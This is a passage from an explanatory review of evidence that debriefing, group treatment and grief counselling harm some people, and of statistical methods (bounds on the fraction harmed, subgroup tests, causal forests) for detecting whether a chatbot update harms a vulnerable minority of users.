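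Only eight of the 30 debriefed patients (27%) and nine of the 31 controls (29%) were high scorers. The debriefed high scorers also had worse injuries, especially to their arms and legs. When the team adjusted for injuries, the effect of debriefing weakened to marginal significance.

Debriefed patients also did worse as a group on general psychiatric symptoms, pain and everyday functioning. Major chronic health problems affected 20% of them and 3% of the controls. For pain and physical recovery, the patients' initial scores made no difference. The hour of treatment therefore seems to have harmed patients on average by some measures, but only the most distressed patients by another.

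Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, tried to find out which part of debriefing mattered. They randomised 236 adults in Amsterdam, about two weeks after an accident or assault, to emotional debriefing, educational debriefing or no session. In emotional debriefing, survivors reconstructed the event and their feelings in detail. Educational debriefing covered their symptoms and ways of coping. Psychologists who did not know each participant's group then interviewed them. The table shows the average PTSD score in each group, on a scale from 0 to 68.

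| Group | Before | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional debriefing | 19.9 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 |
| Educational debriefing | 19.9 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 9.3 |
| No debriefing | 17.7 | 15.9 | 10.5 | 9.6 |

All three groups improved, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (P = 0.33). Without the control group, emotional debriefing would have looked successful because the average score roughly halved in six months.

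A quarter of the participants, 59 people, had at least two symptoms of hyperarousal at the start. Among them, those who received emotional debriefing had significantly more PTSD symptoms six weeks later than those in the control group (P = 0.005 for the difference in effect). The team found no such difference at two weeks or six months, and none after educational debriefing.

The overall comparison had little chance of detecting harm to so few people. The team planned for enough participants to detect an average difference of half a standard deviation, which is about 6 points on this scale. If emotional debriefing harmed only the quarter with hyperarousal, it would have had to raise their scores by about 24 points to move the overall average by 6.

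Both trials suggest that debriefing is riskier for people who are already very distressed, but their results differ on which symptoms matter. Mayou and colleagues found harm in patients with many symptoms of intrusion and avoidance. Sijbrandij and colleagues also tested intrusion and avoidance, but found harm only in people with hyperarousal. The second trial is not a straightforward replication of the first, because Sijbrandij and colleagues used a different definition that counted anyone with even one intrusive symptom as high in intrusion, which included 62% of the participants.

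The Dutch result could also be a product of repeated testing. Three kinds of symptom, two kinds of debriefing and three follow-ups make 18 possible comparisons. A strict correction for 18 tests would require a P value below 0.003, and the Dutch result had a P value of 0.005. Lilienfeld urges caution for a similar reason, calling the subgroup analysis post hoc, or chosen after the fact. The trial paper, however, lists the effect of initial distress as a secondary question.

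Both teams think that reliving a trauma too soon may interfere with recovery. Sijbrandij and colleagues suggest that emotional retelling keeps a highly aroused person alarmed and disrupts how the brain stores the memory. Mayou and colleagues suggest that the instructions led patients to dwell on the accident. These explanations fit the finding that only emotional debriefing did harm in Amsterdam, but neither trial tested them directly.

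Most people who go through debriefing say it helped, even when other measures show that it didn't. Lilienfeld's explanation is that most trauma survivors get better on their own, and those who had a session give it the credit. If debriefing slows their recovery, they have no way of noticing, because they are still improving. A chatbot user who gradually gets over a bereavement could credit the assistant in the same way.

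The wider evidence on debriefing is unfavourable. The Cochrane review *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* includes one trial in which debriefed people had 2.5 times the odds of PTSD at one year (confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). Between 6 and 13 months, symptoms were 0.26 standard deviations more severe in debriefed people. At three years the estimated difference was 0.17, but the interval (−0.34 to 0.67) included a possible benefit. The reviewers called for an end to compulsory debriefing and suggested screening survivors and treating those who need it.

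### Group treatment of delinquent youths

While debriefing seems to harm people through what they go over in the session, group treatment may harm adolescents through the influence of their peers. Dishion, McCord and Poulin (1999), in *When interventions harm*, argue that delinquent adolescents encourage one another's rule-breaking when therapists bring them together. They call this deviancy training. For example, an adolescent who describes a theft and gets an admiring reaction becomes more likely to steal again.

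They based the argument on two experiments: the Cambridge–Somerville study, with its summer camps, and the Adolescent Transitions Program, which offered group sessions to parents, high-risk adolescents or both. Poulin, Dishion and Burraston found that over the next three years, the adolescents who had attended groups reported smoking more, and their teachers reported more delinquent behaviour.

Weiss, Caron and colleagues (2005), in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*, re-examined both experiments and found the evidence weak. In the Adolescent Transitions Program, the rise in delinquency was significant after one year but only marginally so after two and three. The original researchers had formed the hypothesis after seeing the data and had added a second control group without random assignment. Parents reported no significant effect on behaviour in the assessments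 available. Breath tests for carbon monoxide, which detect smoking without relying on teenagers' own reports, suggested more smoking, but the difference was not significant.

Weiss and colleagues also point out that counsellors in the Cambridge–Somerville study may have given more attention to boys who were already struggling. This could explain why McCord found that the boys who got the most attention did worst, which she had taken as a sign that the attention did harm. Summer camp is also unlikely to have caused some of the bad outcomes, such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder.

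A third trial, the Experiment in Juvenile Court, assigned young offenders to an individual volunteer mentor, group counselling, tutoring or ordinary probation. Each of the three volunteer programmes did worse than probation on one of four measures. Only group counselling brought offenders together, so their influence on one another cannot explain all three results. The volunteers had very little training, which may have been the problem.

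Weiss and colleagues doubt that deviancy training in a therapy group could have much effect. Delinquent adolescents usually have delinquent friends already, and a weekly session adds little to the time they spend together. They concede that the sessions could have more influence than their length suggests, because adolescents can unite against the adult in the room. In their own meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, they ran 18 tests for harm from group treatment or signs of deviancy training, and 17 found no support. Lilienfeld notes a possible exception for groups in early adolescence.

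Researchers who believe the harm is real also differ on which adolescents were most vulnerable. Dishion and colleagues concluded that high-risk youths were more vulnerable than low-risk ones. Poulin and colleagues found that the groups had the greatest effect on adolescents who began with little delinquency. Both could be right, because all the participants in the second analysis were at high risk, and those who had done the least so far had the most to learn from the others. Still, a programme that excluded its most delinquent members to protect them would have kept the members most vulnerable to harm. In the debriefing trials, by contrast, the people harmed were those who started with the worst symptoms. A developer therefore cannot assume that users with the most severe problems are always at greatest risk from a change.

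### Lilienfeld's list and its re-examination

Lilienfeld put debriefing, Scared Straight and delinquent peer groups on a list of twelve potentially harmful therapies. The list included only treatments that had caused harm lasting beyond the treatment, and only if independent researchers had replicated the finding. Lilienfeld rated ten of them "probably" harmful for some people and two "possibly" harmful for some. The harms ranged from false accusations of child abuse to the deaths of children whom therapists had wrapped in blankets and squeezed to imitate birth.

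For rare events like these, repeated case reports can be strong evidence without a trial. But they are much less informative about common problems such as depression, which often get worse without treatment. An estimated 3% to 10% of psychotherapy clients are worse off after therapy than before it, but some of them would have got worse anyway. The estimate also leaves out clients who improved less than they would have without therapy.

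Relaxation training, one of the two "possible" entries, may harm some people, although most find it pleasant. In one experiment with patients with generalised anxiety, 31% became more tense during muscle relaxation and 54% during meditation. Some people with panic disorder have had panic attacks during exercises that direct attention to bodily sensations. Lilienfeld warns that nobody had established whether these reactions outlast the session, or whether they are more common than in untreated patients. Relaxation also helps many anxious people, so an average could easily hide the people who react badly.

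Lilienfeld compiled the list partly by searching a database for words such as "harmful" and "deterioration". Such a search is likely to miss studies that looked for harm and found none. On the other hand, researchers whose treatment caused harm may not have published the result.

Williams, Botanov and colleagues (2021), in *Potentially harmful therapies*, examined the statistical evidence in more than 70 reports on the listed treatments. They asked whether the statistics were reported correctly, whether the studies were large enough, whether significant results were more common than expected for studies of that size, and whether the data fitted harm better than no effect or a benefit. Most of the answers were ambiguous. The table compares the original list with the team's findings, as summarised in the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'*.

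| Treatment | Lilienfeld's verdict | After re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Debriefing after trauma | Probably harmful for some | Evidence of harm more consistent than for the others |
| Scared Straight | Probably harmful for some | Evidence of harm more consistent than for the others |
| Grief counselling for normal bereavement | Probably harmful for some | Harm unlikely, possible benefit |
| DARE drug education | Probably harmful for some | Harm unlikely, no evidence of benefit |
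| Boot camps for conduct disorder | Probably harmful for some | Too little data |

DARE is a universal programme in which police officers teach whole classes, rather than only children with a known problem, about the risks of drugs and how to resist pressure to try them. About half of US school districts used it in the early to mid-1990s. Several trials suggested that DARE and similar programmes increased drinking, but many others found no effect, and a re-analysis of the published results supported the finding of no effect. However, the re-analysis could not detect harm to any subgroup that the original researchers had not reported separately.

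The results for boot camps were unusually scattered. In an earlier meta-analysis, 9 studies found a benefit, 8 found harm and 12 found no significant effect. The reviewers could not explain the pattern by the offenders' ages or the studies' designs. If boot camps had no effect, chance would still put some studies on each side of zero, but few of those results should be statistically significant. The camps may have differed in ways that the reviewers did not measure.

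### The claim that 38% of grief-counselling clients are harmed

Grief counselling is on the list largely because of a 2000 analysis by Neimeyer of 23 randomised trials, which Lilienfeld cites. Counselling helped slightly on average, by 0.13 standard deviations, but according to the analysis, 38% of clients would have ended up better off without it. The share who deteriorated was close to 50% among people with normal grief and 17% among those with traumatic grief.

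These figures give a small average benefit, a large share of people harmed, and a moderator that separates those people from the rest, which is what a developer would want to know about an assistant. But a percentage of this kind always depends on assumptions, because the clients who would have done better without counselling cannot be counted in any trial.

Lilienfeld's account also uses two meanings of harm. The 38% refers to clients who would have done better without counselling, while the figures for normal and traumatic grief refer to clients who were worse after therapy than before it. Citing the 38% as the share of clients who "get worse" confuses the two.

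A large overlap between the outcomes of treated and untreated people can easily look like harm. Suppose counselling helped every client by exactly 0.13 standard deviations and outcomes followed a bell curve. If a researcher picked one counselled and one uncounselled person at random, the uncounselled person would be doing better about 46% of the time, even though counselling had harmed nobody.

Another reason for concern, according to Lilienfeld, is that outcomes varied more among counselled people than among the others. This would happen if counselling helped some clients and hurt the rest, but also if it helped everyone by different amounts. Greater variation is therefore a reason to look for moderators but doesn't show that anyone was harmed. When Williams and colleagues re-examined the evidence, grief therapy was the only treatment that showed promise of benefit.

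### When and how the harm became visible

The harm in these studies appeared at very different times. The Cambridge–Somerville researchers found no harm after three or eleven years, but did after thirty. In Oxford the gap was present at four months and remained at three years. In Amsterdam the harm appeared at six weeks and had gone by six months. A single follow-up, early or late, can therefore miss harm. Repeated follow-ups are less likely to miss it, although each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

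Participants' feelings about a programme can't bias official records as they can interviews, and records include people who wouldn't answer a letter. In the late 1970s McCord had records for 98% of the men, while the interviews and questionnaires covered 68%. Objective measures can also keep researchers from exaggerating harm, as the breath tests did for teenage smoking.

But the debriefing trials found harm without official records, using what patients reported about their symptoms, pain and daily lives. It was important that the trials asked people how they were rather than what they thought of the session, and compared their answers with those of a control group. In Amsterdam, the interviewers also didn't know who had been debriefed, so their expectations could not influence the scores.

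Participants sometimes notice harm that the staff miss. In research on encounter groups, where people met for frank emotional discussion, members reported deterioration that the leaders had not seen. A favourable opinion of a programme is weak evidence that it is safe, but a participant's complaint deserves attention even if the staff see no problem.

Dropout can also hide harm. The Oxford team lost 45 of its 106 patients by the three-year follow-up, and the Amsterdam team had no six-month interview for a quarter of its participants. The Oxford patients who dropped out had initial symptoms similar to those of the patients who stayed, but that doesn't show what happened to them later. Some people abandon a treatment because it is making them worse, so Lilienfeld recommends keeping everyone in the analysis and accounting for the missing results.

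Both debriefing trials measured symptoms before the session, which made it possible to compare more and less distressed people. Measurements taken only at the end would have shown some people with severe symptoms in every group, but not which of them had started out that way. Characteristics recorded during treatment are a poor substitute because the treatment may have influenced them. Examples are the attention a boy got from his counsellor and the hours a person spends with an assistant.

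### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

The control groups for these programmes usually had no programme at all, whereas the controls in an A/B test of an assistant update keep the old version, which may already be harming the same people. The test would then detect only the harm the update adds. The difference between two versions may also be much smaller than the difference between five years of visits and none.

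The dose is harder to define for an assistant. A debriefing session took about an hour, and a Cambridge–Somerville boy saw his counsellor roughly 130 times. Staff set the schedule in both cases, but users of an assistant set their own. Most people use it for occasional questions, while someone who is lonely or in distress may talk to it for hours a day. A change that makes the assistant more appealing to that person increases the dose as well as altering the content. None of the programmes tested a change of this kind.

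Comparing heavy and light users is also unreliable, because users choose how much to use an assistant. If heavy users are more depressed, the assistant may have made them depressed, or depressed people may have turned to it. The same problem arose in Cambridge and Somerville, where counsellors gave more attention to struggling boys. Randomly assigning users to versions avoids it, as long as the developer compares everyone assigned to each version and not only those who used it a lot. Users can also leave whenever they like, which may protect those who dislike a harmful change but not those who enjoy it.

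The Oxford finding rests on 17 people, while the developer of a popular assistant has hundreds of millions of users. If one user in 300 were vulnerable to a change, a trial the size of the Amsterdam one would include fewer than one such person on average, but a test on 300,000 users would include about 1,000. The developer would still have to identify these people and find out how they were doing, which took questionnaires in Oxford and clinical interviews in Amsterdam.

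The older studies had more time to detect harm than a study of an assistant may have. McCord found signs of harm thirty years after the programme ended. Developers may update an assistant several times a year, so they could replace the version that caused a harm before the harm appeared, even if it took only six months.

The proposed mechanisms apply only partly to assistants. Deviancy training needs an audience of peers, and a chatbot conversation usually has no other people in it. An assistant that praises a harmful plan might encourage it in a similar way, but the trials of adolescent groups did not test that. Emotional debriefing is a closer match, because an assistant can easily prompt a distressed user to go over a traumatic event in detail. In the Amsterdam trial, though, a trained psychologist led the debriefing, which lasted no more than an hour, and the trial excluded anyone with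 suicidal thoughts.

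## What a randomised experiment can reveal about the share of people harmed

The trials of debriefing and mentoring compared groups, so they could show that treated people did worse on average but not what share of them the treatment hurt. A developer about to release a new version of an assistant would want to know that share, which statisticians call the fraction harmed or the fraction negatively affected. Even a perfect experiment with unlimited users usually can't measure it, but it can put limits on it.

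### Why the fraction harmed stays unknown

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with a drug and 10% die with a placebo. The drug may do nothing to anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. Both possibilities produce the same death rates, and a larger trial would only measure those rates more precisely. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers would need to know how each patient would fare both with the drug and with the placebo.

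Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that an experiment can determine the exact fraction of users harmed only if, within every group the developer can distinguish, everyone has the same outcome under at least one version. Real outcomes are rarely this uniform, but if nobody's symptoms worsened with the new version, for example, the fraction whose symptoms it worsened is zero.

Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, use the random assignment itself to learn a little more. For each number of participants who might have been harmed, they count the possible assignments that would have produced the observed result. A number with more such assignments is more likely, but they describe this evidence as weak.

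### The narrowest possible range

Kallus works out the narrowest range that the data allow for a yes/no outcome, where 1 is good and 0 is bad. Let X stand for the characteristics recorded before the test. Among users with characteristics X, μ(X,0) is the share who do well with the old version and μ(X,1) the share who do well with the new one. The difference, μ(X,1) − μ(X,0), is the conditional average treatment effect, τ(X). With E meaning the average over all users, the range is

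E[max(−τ(X), 0)] ≤ fraction harmed ≤ E[min(μ(X,0), 1 − μ(X,1))].

The lower bound on the share of people harmed adds up the net losses across groups. If the share of a group doing well falls by 20 percentage points, the change must have harmed at least 20% of that group. It may have harmed more, because other members' gains can offset the extra losses. A group that gains on average adds zero to the bound, so its gains cannot cancel another group's losses.

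A harmed user would do badly with the new version and well with the old one. The harmed share of a group therefore cannot exceed either the share who do well with the old version or the share who do badly with the new one, so the upper bound is the smaller of these two shares.

Suppose 90% of users avoid worse symptoms with the old version and 92% with the new one. If the developer knows nothing else about them, the share harmed by the change could be anything from 0 to 8%. Now suppose the developer can identify a vulnerable 5% of users, among whom the share avoiding worse symptoms drops from 80% to 60%.

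| Users | Avoid worsening, old version | Avoid worsening, new version | Harmed, as a share of all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no characteristics known | 90% | 92% | 0 to 8% |
| The vulnerable 5% | 80% | 60% | 1% to 2% |
| The other 95% | 90.5% | 93.7% | 0 to 6% |
| Both groups combined | 90% | 92% | 1% to 8% |

Splitting the results by one recorded characteristic shows that the new version certainly harms some people, and in which group to look for them. The upper bound stays at 8% because in both groups the limit is the number of people who do badly with the new version, and splitting them up doesn't change the total. The upper bound falls only if the developer can identify people who would mostly do badly with either version. If the share of the 5% group who do well had instead fallen from 20% to 10%, with the overall figures unchanged, the range would be 0.5% to 4.5%.

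A rough marker of vulnerability may be useless. Suppose a questionnaire flags all of the vulnerable 5% along with some other users, who gain as much as the unflagged users. If it flags 20% of users, the lower bound on the share harmed is about 0.5%. If it flags more than about 37%, the others' gains outweigh the vulnerable users' losses and the bound returns to zero. A developer that records only age and country could therefore run a very large test and find no sign of harm.

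These figures assume the developer knows the rates exactly. In real data, chance will make some small groups seem to lose, and adding up their apparent losses would make the lower bound too high. Kallus guards against this by using one part of the data to pick the groups that seem to lose and another part to measure their losses. Picking the wrong groups then tends to make the bound too low instead.

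A welfare score can reveal harm that a yes/no outcome misses, even without data on users' characteristics. If 5% of users score below 10 with the new version but only 3% score 10 or below with the old one, then at least 2% would score above 10 with the old version and below 10 with the new one, whatever happened to the average. Kallus gives a general formula for such outcomes, and *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) lists several earlier papers with bounds for graded and continuous scores.

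Bounds calculated from thumbs up would still miss harmed users who are satisfied.

### French job counselling

Kallus tried the method on a large experiment by Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, who randomly offered unemployed people in France one of three services: standard help from the public employment service, intensive counselling from a public agency, or similar counselling from private agencies. The outcome was whether a person had a job within six months.

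Replacing the private counselling with the public kind would raise re-employment by an estimated 1.22 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.35 to 2.8), so a policymaker might well approve the change, especially if it saved money. The lower bound on the fraction harmed was zero without data on individual characteristics, but adding characteristics such as education, work experience and family situation raised it above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found work through private counselling would therefore have stayed unemployed with the public programme. Moving people from standard help to either kind of intensive counselling would also have left some unemployed who would otherwise have found work.

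The characteristics narrowed the range only slightly, and the method cannot identify the people harmed. Kallus suggests starting with the groups whose average effect is zero or negative.

### The average effect on the worst-affected share

The fraction harmed counts a slight loss the same as a serious one. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) studies a second measure that takes severity into account, which is the average effect among the people with the worst individual effects, such as the worst 10%. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the average effect was slightly positive overall but −0.32 points for the worst-affected 10% and −2 points for the worst-affected 2%.

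A randomised experiment also cannot directly measure the average effect on the worst-affected 10% of users. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with the same spread under both versions of the assistant, and the new version raises the average by 0.1 standard deviations. If every user gains equally, the worst-affected 10% also gain 0.1 standard deviations. If instead the correlation between a user's two possible scores is 0.9, the worst-affected 10% lose an average of 0.68 standard deviations. The developer would see the same two bell curves in both cases.

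The developer can, however, rank users by the average effect for people like them, τ(X), and calculate the average effect on the bottom 10%. The 10% who are actually worst affected do at least as badly on average, because individuals vary around their group's average. A negative result therefore means that some users are harmed, though some may be harmed even if the result is positive.

In the French data, Kallus found with 90% confidence that the average effect was negative for the worst-affected 56% of jobseekers, ranked in this way. The share harmed by the change would be smaller than 56%, because only people who would have found work with private counselling could lose out, and they were about a quarter of all jobseekers. Using just four characteristics (age, dropping out of high school, African origin and living in the Paris region), Kallus detected no significant risk in the same people.

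### Should decisions depend on who would have done better?

Mueller and Pearl argue that decisions should account for individual harm, and that data on people's own choices can help estimate it. In their invented example, a trial of a drug for a deadly disease gives the same results for men and women. A survey then records who takes the drug when free to choose, and who survives.

| | Women | Men |
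|---|---|---|
| Survive if assigned the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Survive if assigned no drug | 21% | 21% |
| Choose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survive, among those who choose it | 27% | 70% |
| Survive, among those who avoid it | 70% | 70% |
| Saved by the drug | 28% | 49% |
| Killed by the drug | 0% | 21% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Among men, 30% avoid the drug and 70% of those survive, which is 21% of all men. In the trial, 21% of men survive without the drug, so every man who can survive without it must be an avoider. By the same reasoning, the men who choose the drug and live are all of the 49% who can survive with it, so the drug would kill any avoider who took it, including the 21% of men who would otherwise have lived. Among women, the choosers account for all the deaths that occur with the drug, so the avoiders would survive with it and it harms none of them.

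An assistant's developer could collect similar data by assigning versions at random to some users and letting others choose. The users needn't choose wisely, as long as their choices are related to how they fare. But the two groups of users must be alike, and a version must affect people in the same way whether they chose it or not. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider these conditions implausible. They cite an arthritis trial whose two parts had nearly identical designs. The patients in the two parts still differed in important ways, and even those on the same drug had different results. The example's numbers also give an exact share of people harmed, whereas real data would normally give a range.

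Dawid and Senn also reject the goal, calling the approach "dangerously misguided". They think a doctor should give each patient the treatment that offers the best chance of recovery among patients with the same known characteristics. Suppose a cautious doctor prescribes the drug only if it saves more than three times as many people as it kills. The drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, so the doctor withholds it, and 21% of men survive instead of 49%.

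Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, show that ordinary averages can detect the same harm. Combining the trial with the survey, they find that the drug lowers survival by 70 percentage points among men who would avoid it and raises survival by 70 points among men who would choose it. They prove that, given the same data, the two approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases. Kallus's lower bound is also above zero only if some recorded group is worse off on average. A developer trying to detect harm can therefore look for such a group without choosing between the two approaches.

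The disagreement matters more when a developer has to decide how much weight to give harm. Gelman and Mikhaeil's *Russian roulette* (2024) describes a choice between two guns, one with six chambers and one with seven, each holding a single bullet. The seven-chambered gun is safer. But if the two spins are independent, switching to it saves the player in 6 cases out of 42 and kills them in 5. A rule that counts harms double would therefore choose the six-chambered gun, even though it is more dangerous.

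In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to demand cash bail. Bail would prevent a rearrest for 14% of people and cause one for 12%. In this case, giving extra weight to harm caused by the state no longer seems absurd, and they prove that such preferences can be consistent. They also explain that, with only two options, any weighting that an experiment can evaluate exactly leads to the same choice as one based only on actual outcomes. A developer that wants to give extra weight to harm will therefore usually have to work with a range rather than an exact value.

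Sometimes the range is narrow enough to decide. Dawid and Senn give another example in which the drug kills between 0 and 12% of patients and saves 28 percentage points more than it kills. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) points out that even the cautious doctor would prescribe it, because at worst it saves 40% and kills 12%. In the example with the vulnerable 5%, however, a developer that weighed each harm twice as heavily as each benefit would release the new version only if it harmed fewer than 2% of users. The range there is 1% to 8%, so the developer can't tell whether to release it.

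The roulette example also shows why a high upper bound need not be alarming. Suppose the new version cuts every user's risk of worsening from 10% to 8%, and chance determines who worsens independently under each version. Then 7.2% of users would worsen with the new version but not with the old, even though the new version raised nobody's risk. By contrast, a fall from 80% to 60% within a known group means that the risk has risen for at least some of its members.

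### Switching one person between versions

Another approach is a cross-over trial, in which each participant receives both versions at different times, in random order. One period on each version isn't enough to measure an individual's response, because the person may have had a bad week during one of them, so the researchers must repeat the switch.

Suppose a user's mood varies randomly from week to week with a standard deviation of 1 point. After one week on each version, the difference in the user's average mood between versions has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so an apparent 2-point harm could easily be chance. After eight weeks on each, the standard error is 0.5 points, and a 2-point harm would stand out, though a 0.1-point effect still would not. If the differences vary between users more than chance would produce, the developer also learns that the choice of version affects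 people differently, without having to guess which characteristic matters.

Individual results can still mislead. Dawid and Senn describe a trial by Shumaker and Metzler in which volunteers took each of two formulations of a drug twice. There was no evidence that the difference between the formulations varied from person to person, so the average over all volunteers was a better guide to the difference for each volunteer than that volunteer's own result.

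The design works best for effects that appear quickly and then disappear, such as a poor night's sleep after a late conversation, and fails when harm lasts. Suppose a user's mood score is 6 with the old version, and a week with the new one permanently lowers it to 4. If the user starts with the old version and alternates weekly for four weeks, the weekly scores are 6, 4, 4 and 4. The old version averages 5 and the new one 4, so the harm looks half as large as it is. If the user starts with the new version, every score is 4 and the comparison shows no harm.

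A break between versions helps only if the harm fades during it. In the Oxford debriefing trial, among the patients who were most distressed at the start, those who were debriefed were still worse off after three years than those who weren't. Someone who has lost friends or come to believe in a conspiracy won't recover just because the developer restores the old version, and switching them back to the new version to confirm the result would risk hurting them again. A developer could detect lasting harm by keeping some users on the old version throughout, but that would again compare different people, so it could reveal only average effects and bounds on the share harmed.

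## Statistical methods for finding the subgroup that is harmed

An experiment can show that a change harms some users if a group the developer can recognise does worse on average with the change than without it. The simplest method is to test one subgroup that the developer already suspects is harmed. Newer methods search through hundreds of characteristics, but they still need many people when the harmed group is small, and they find only harm that the chosen outcome measures.

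### Testing a subgroup chosen in advance

Suppose a developer suspects that a warmer version of its assistant harms isolated users. Before the A/B test begins, it records who is isolated and writes down its prediction. Afterwards it fits the equation

Y = a + bW + cG + d(W × G) + error.

Y is a welfare score, and higher scores are better. W is 1 for users with the new version and 0 for users with the old one, and G is 1 for isolated users and 0 for everyone else. The effect of the new version is b for users who aren't isolated and b + d for isolated users. The developer uses an interaction test to check whether d is further from zero than chance would explain.

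To show harm, the developer also has to test whether b + d, the effect on isolated users, is below zero. A negative d shows only that the effect is worse for isolated users than for others. If b is 0.5 and d is −0.3, isolated users still gain 0.2 points. Even when both groups benefit equally, the benefit is often statistically significant for most users but not for isolated ones, because the isolated group is smaller. A difference in significance therefore doesn't show that the effects differ.

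The test works only if the developer has guessed the right characteristic and recorded it. Even then, *Application of causal forests to randomised controlled trial data* (Van Vogt, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) points out that a significant interaction doesn't always give doctors a subgroup they can act on. If harm increases gradually with loneliness, for example, the test doesn't show how lonely a user must be before the developer should worry. And if the change harms only people who are both isolated and prone to delusions, testing each characteristic separately will make the harm look smaller by averaging in people who have only one.

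### How many people the test needs

Suppose 10% of isolated users get worse over three months with the old version and 12% with the new one. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of isolated users needed in each arm (the group using each version) is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is 0.10 and p₁ is 0.12. This gives about 3,830. If isolated people make up 2% of users and the developer doesn't recruit extra ones, it needs about 192,000 users per arm. The table shows how the number changes with the size of the harm and of the subgroup.

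| Share getting worse, old → new version | Subgroup members per arm | All users per arm, if subgroup is 2% | All users per arm, if subgroup is 1 in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 11% | 14,700 | 737,000 | 4.4 million |
| 10% → 12% | 3,830 | 192,000 | 1.15 million |
| 10% → 15% | 680 | 34,000 | 205,000 |
| 10% → 20% | 196 | 9,800 | 59,000 |

The interaction test, which compares isolated users with everyone else, requires only about 2% more users than the 192,000, because it measures the effect on the other 98% very precisely. If the change affected only isolated users, the share of all users getting worse would rise from 10% to 10.04%, and the developer would need about 8.8 million users per arm to detect the harm from the overall average.

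These figures count only people whose outcomes the developer has measured. If one user in three answers the follow-up questionnaire, the developer needs about 575,000 users instead of 192,000. The figures also depend on the developer identifying isolated users correctly. If half the people it labels as isolated are not, and the change doesn't affect them, the rate in the labelled group rises only from 10% to 11%, and the developer needs almost four times as many labelled people.

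Existing chatbot trials are much smaller. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025) randomised nearly 1,000 people for 28 days, so a 2% subgroup would have about 20 members, divided among several experimental conditions. They report that the effects of voice conversations on well-being depended on users' initial emotional state and on how long they used the chatbot. Only initial emotional state can serve as a moderator.

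### False discoveries

A developer that doesn't know which subgroup to suspect may test many. If a change has no effect on anyone, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of a significant result. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance that at least one false positive indicates harm rather than benefit is about 40%.

The best-known example is ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. *Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how the researchers divided the patients by star sign and picked the signs for which aspirin looked least promising.

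| Star sign | Deaths within a month, aspirin | Deaths within a month, no aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Everyone | 804 (9.4%) | 1,016 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed useless for Libras and Geminis but appeared to halve deaths among Capricorns. Nobody believed this, but doctors can easily believe an equally weak result about a more plausible subgroup. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, a 1978 trial with only 179 women suggested that aspirin didn't prevent strokes in women after a transient ischaemic attack (mini-stroke). US regulators approved aspirin for this use only in men, and did not extend the approval to women until 1998.

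The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each P value must be below 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. However, each subgroup must then be about 90% larger to give the same chance of detecting real harm.

When there are hundreds of tests, a developer may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of its findings that are false. The developer usually does this by ranking the P values from smallest to largest and comparing the one at rank k with a threshold of k/m times the rate it will tolerate, where m is the number of tests. It accepts every result up to the last one whose P value is at or below its threshold. *False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) applies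 this kind of control to A/B tests.

Replication with new users is more convincing. Suppose a change harms 20 of 1,000 subgroups and doesn't affect the rest. Uncorrected tests with 80% power would flag about 16 of the harmed subgroups and about 25 of the unaffected ones. In a second experiment of the same size, about 13 of the 16 would show harm again, but probably no more than one of the 25 would.

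A second experiment also gives a less biased estimate of the size of the harm. If the true increase in the rate of worsening is 1 percentage point and the standard error is also 1 point, only estimates of about 2 points or more are significant, so any significant estimate of harm is at least about twice the true value. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) examines this kind of bias when researchers find a harmed subgroup and measure the effect on it with the same data.

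Peto accepts one subgroup analysis if the researchers specify it beforehand, with a good reason and a predicted direction. Otherwise, Peto thinks the overall result is often a better guide to the effect in a subgroup than the subgroup's own figures. Relying on the overall result is sensible for aspirin, which probably works much the same whatever a patient's star sign. It is riskier for an assistant, because a developer that applied the average benefit to isolated users would be assuming that the change doesn't harm them, when it needs to find out whether it does.

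### Causal forests

A causal forest is a machine-learning method that searches for characteristics associated with different treatment effects. In the version by Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the users and divide it into two halves.
2. In one half, consider ways of splitting users by a characteristic, such as age under 25, and estimate the effect on each side. Choose the split that makes the estimated effects vary most.
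3. Split each of the resulting groups in the same way until they are small. The final groups are called leaves, and the whole set of splits is a tree.
4. In the other half, estimate the effect in each leaf as the average outcome with the new version minus the average outcome with the old one.
5. Repeat with many subsamples. The predicted effect for a user, an estimate of τ(X), is the average over the trees of the estimates for that user's leaf.

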